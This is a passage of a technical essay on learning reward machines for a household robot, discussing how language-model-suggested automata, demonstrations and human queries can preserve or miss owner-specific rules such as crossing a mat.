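Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call common sense a possible "double-edged sword" when rules are subtle or counterintuitive, and expect demonstrations to correct the model in such cases. That can work in their grid, where the robot could have gone straight from the water to the recharging tile. But in the kitchen with one door and a mat, demonstrations can't correct a model that assumes anyone coming in should wipe their feet, because every demonstration fits that rule even when the owner doesn't care.

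Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, ask a language model for a whole automaton that marks which sequences might earn a reward. The learner looks for the smallest reward machine that fits its episodes and gives no positive reward to any sequence the automaton rejects. If a rewarded episode contradicts the automaton, the learner requests a new one. After a fixed number of requests, it continues without the language model. In two case studies, the method sped up learning by 30%.

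This check finds only some mistakes. Suppose the language model supplies A′ for House 1. Every rewarded episode there crosses the carpet, so none contradicts A′. A search for the machine with the fewest states would have returned A without this suggestion, but now it has to keep the carpet step. The same mechanism would preserve the mat step for an owner who wants clean wheels. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues acknowledge that when some label sequences cannot occur, any reward machine that agrees with the true one on the sequences that can occur is a valid solution.

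Their driving example shows how a convention that is sensible in one place can be wrong in another. They tell the model to act as an expert on American traffic rules and ask how to turn right at an intersection. An automaton based on the American answer would omit a necessary check in Britain, where people drive on the left and a right turn crosses oncoming traffic.

Later systems such as RM-VLM also use pretrained models to write specifications. Better models will probably make fewer reasoning errors, but general knowledge is not enough to determine what a particular owner wants.

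### Wrong answers and missing houses

A new house can give the most convincing evidence, but it may be impossible to provide one. An owner can roll up a carpet more easily than add a second staircase. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that building environments can be laborious and suggest preparing a small set of new ones before each round.

A simulator can easily generate new houses, but someone has to program the reward for arriving where there is no carpet. A designer who writes that reward has already decided whether the carpet matters, so the simulated episode adds no information about it. An expert who demonstrates the task in the simulator can provide new information.

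People can answer questions without a new house, but they make mistakes, and standard L\* assumes that every answer is correct. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in the 17 questions from the carpet example is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%.

It is safer to ask only about sequences on which the remaining candidates disagree. One question is enough to distinguish A from A′. If each question splits the candidates in half, ten questions can reduce 1,000 candidates to one, and with so few questions the person has time to consider each answer carefully.

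Repeating a question doesn't help when the person overlooks the same thing as the learner. An owner whose kitchen has always had a mat may read "bare floor, kitchen" and approve it, picturing a robot that has just wiped its wheels. The learner should name what is missing: "The robot entered the kitchen without crossing the mat. Has it done its job?" It can ask this only if "mat" is on its list of features.

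A language model can easily answer thousands of such questions, and it may have information about houses the owner has never seen. But if the written task is only "go to the kitchen", the right answer about the mat is "unsure", and the learner should ask the owner.
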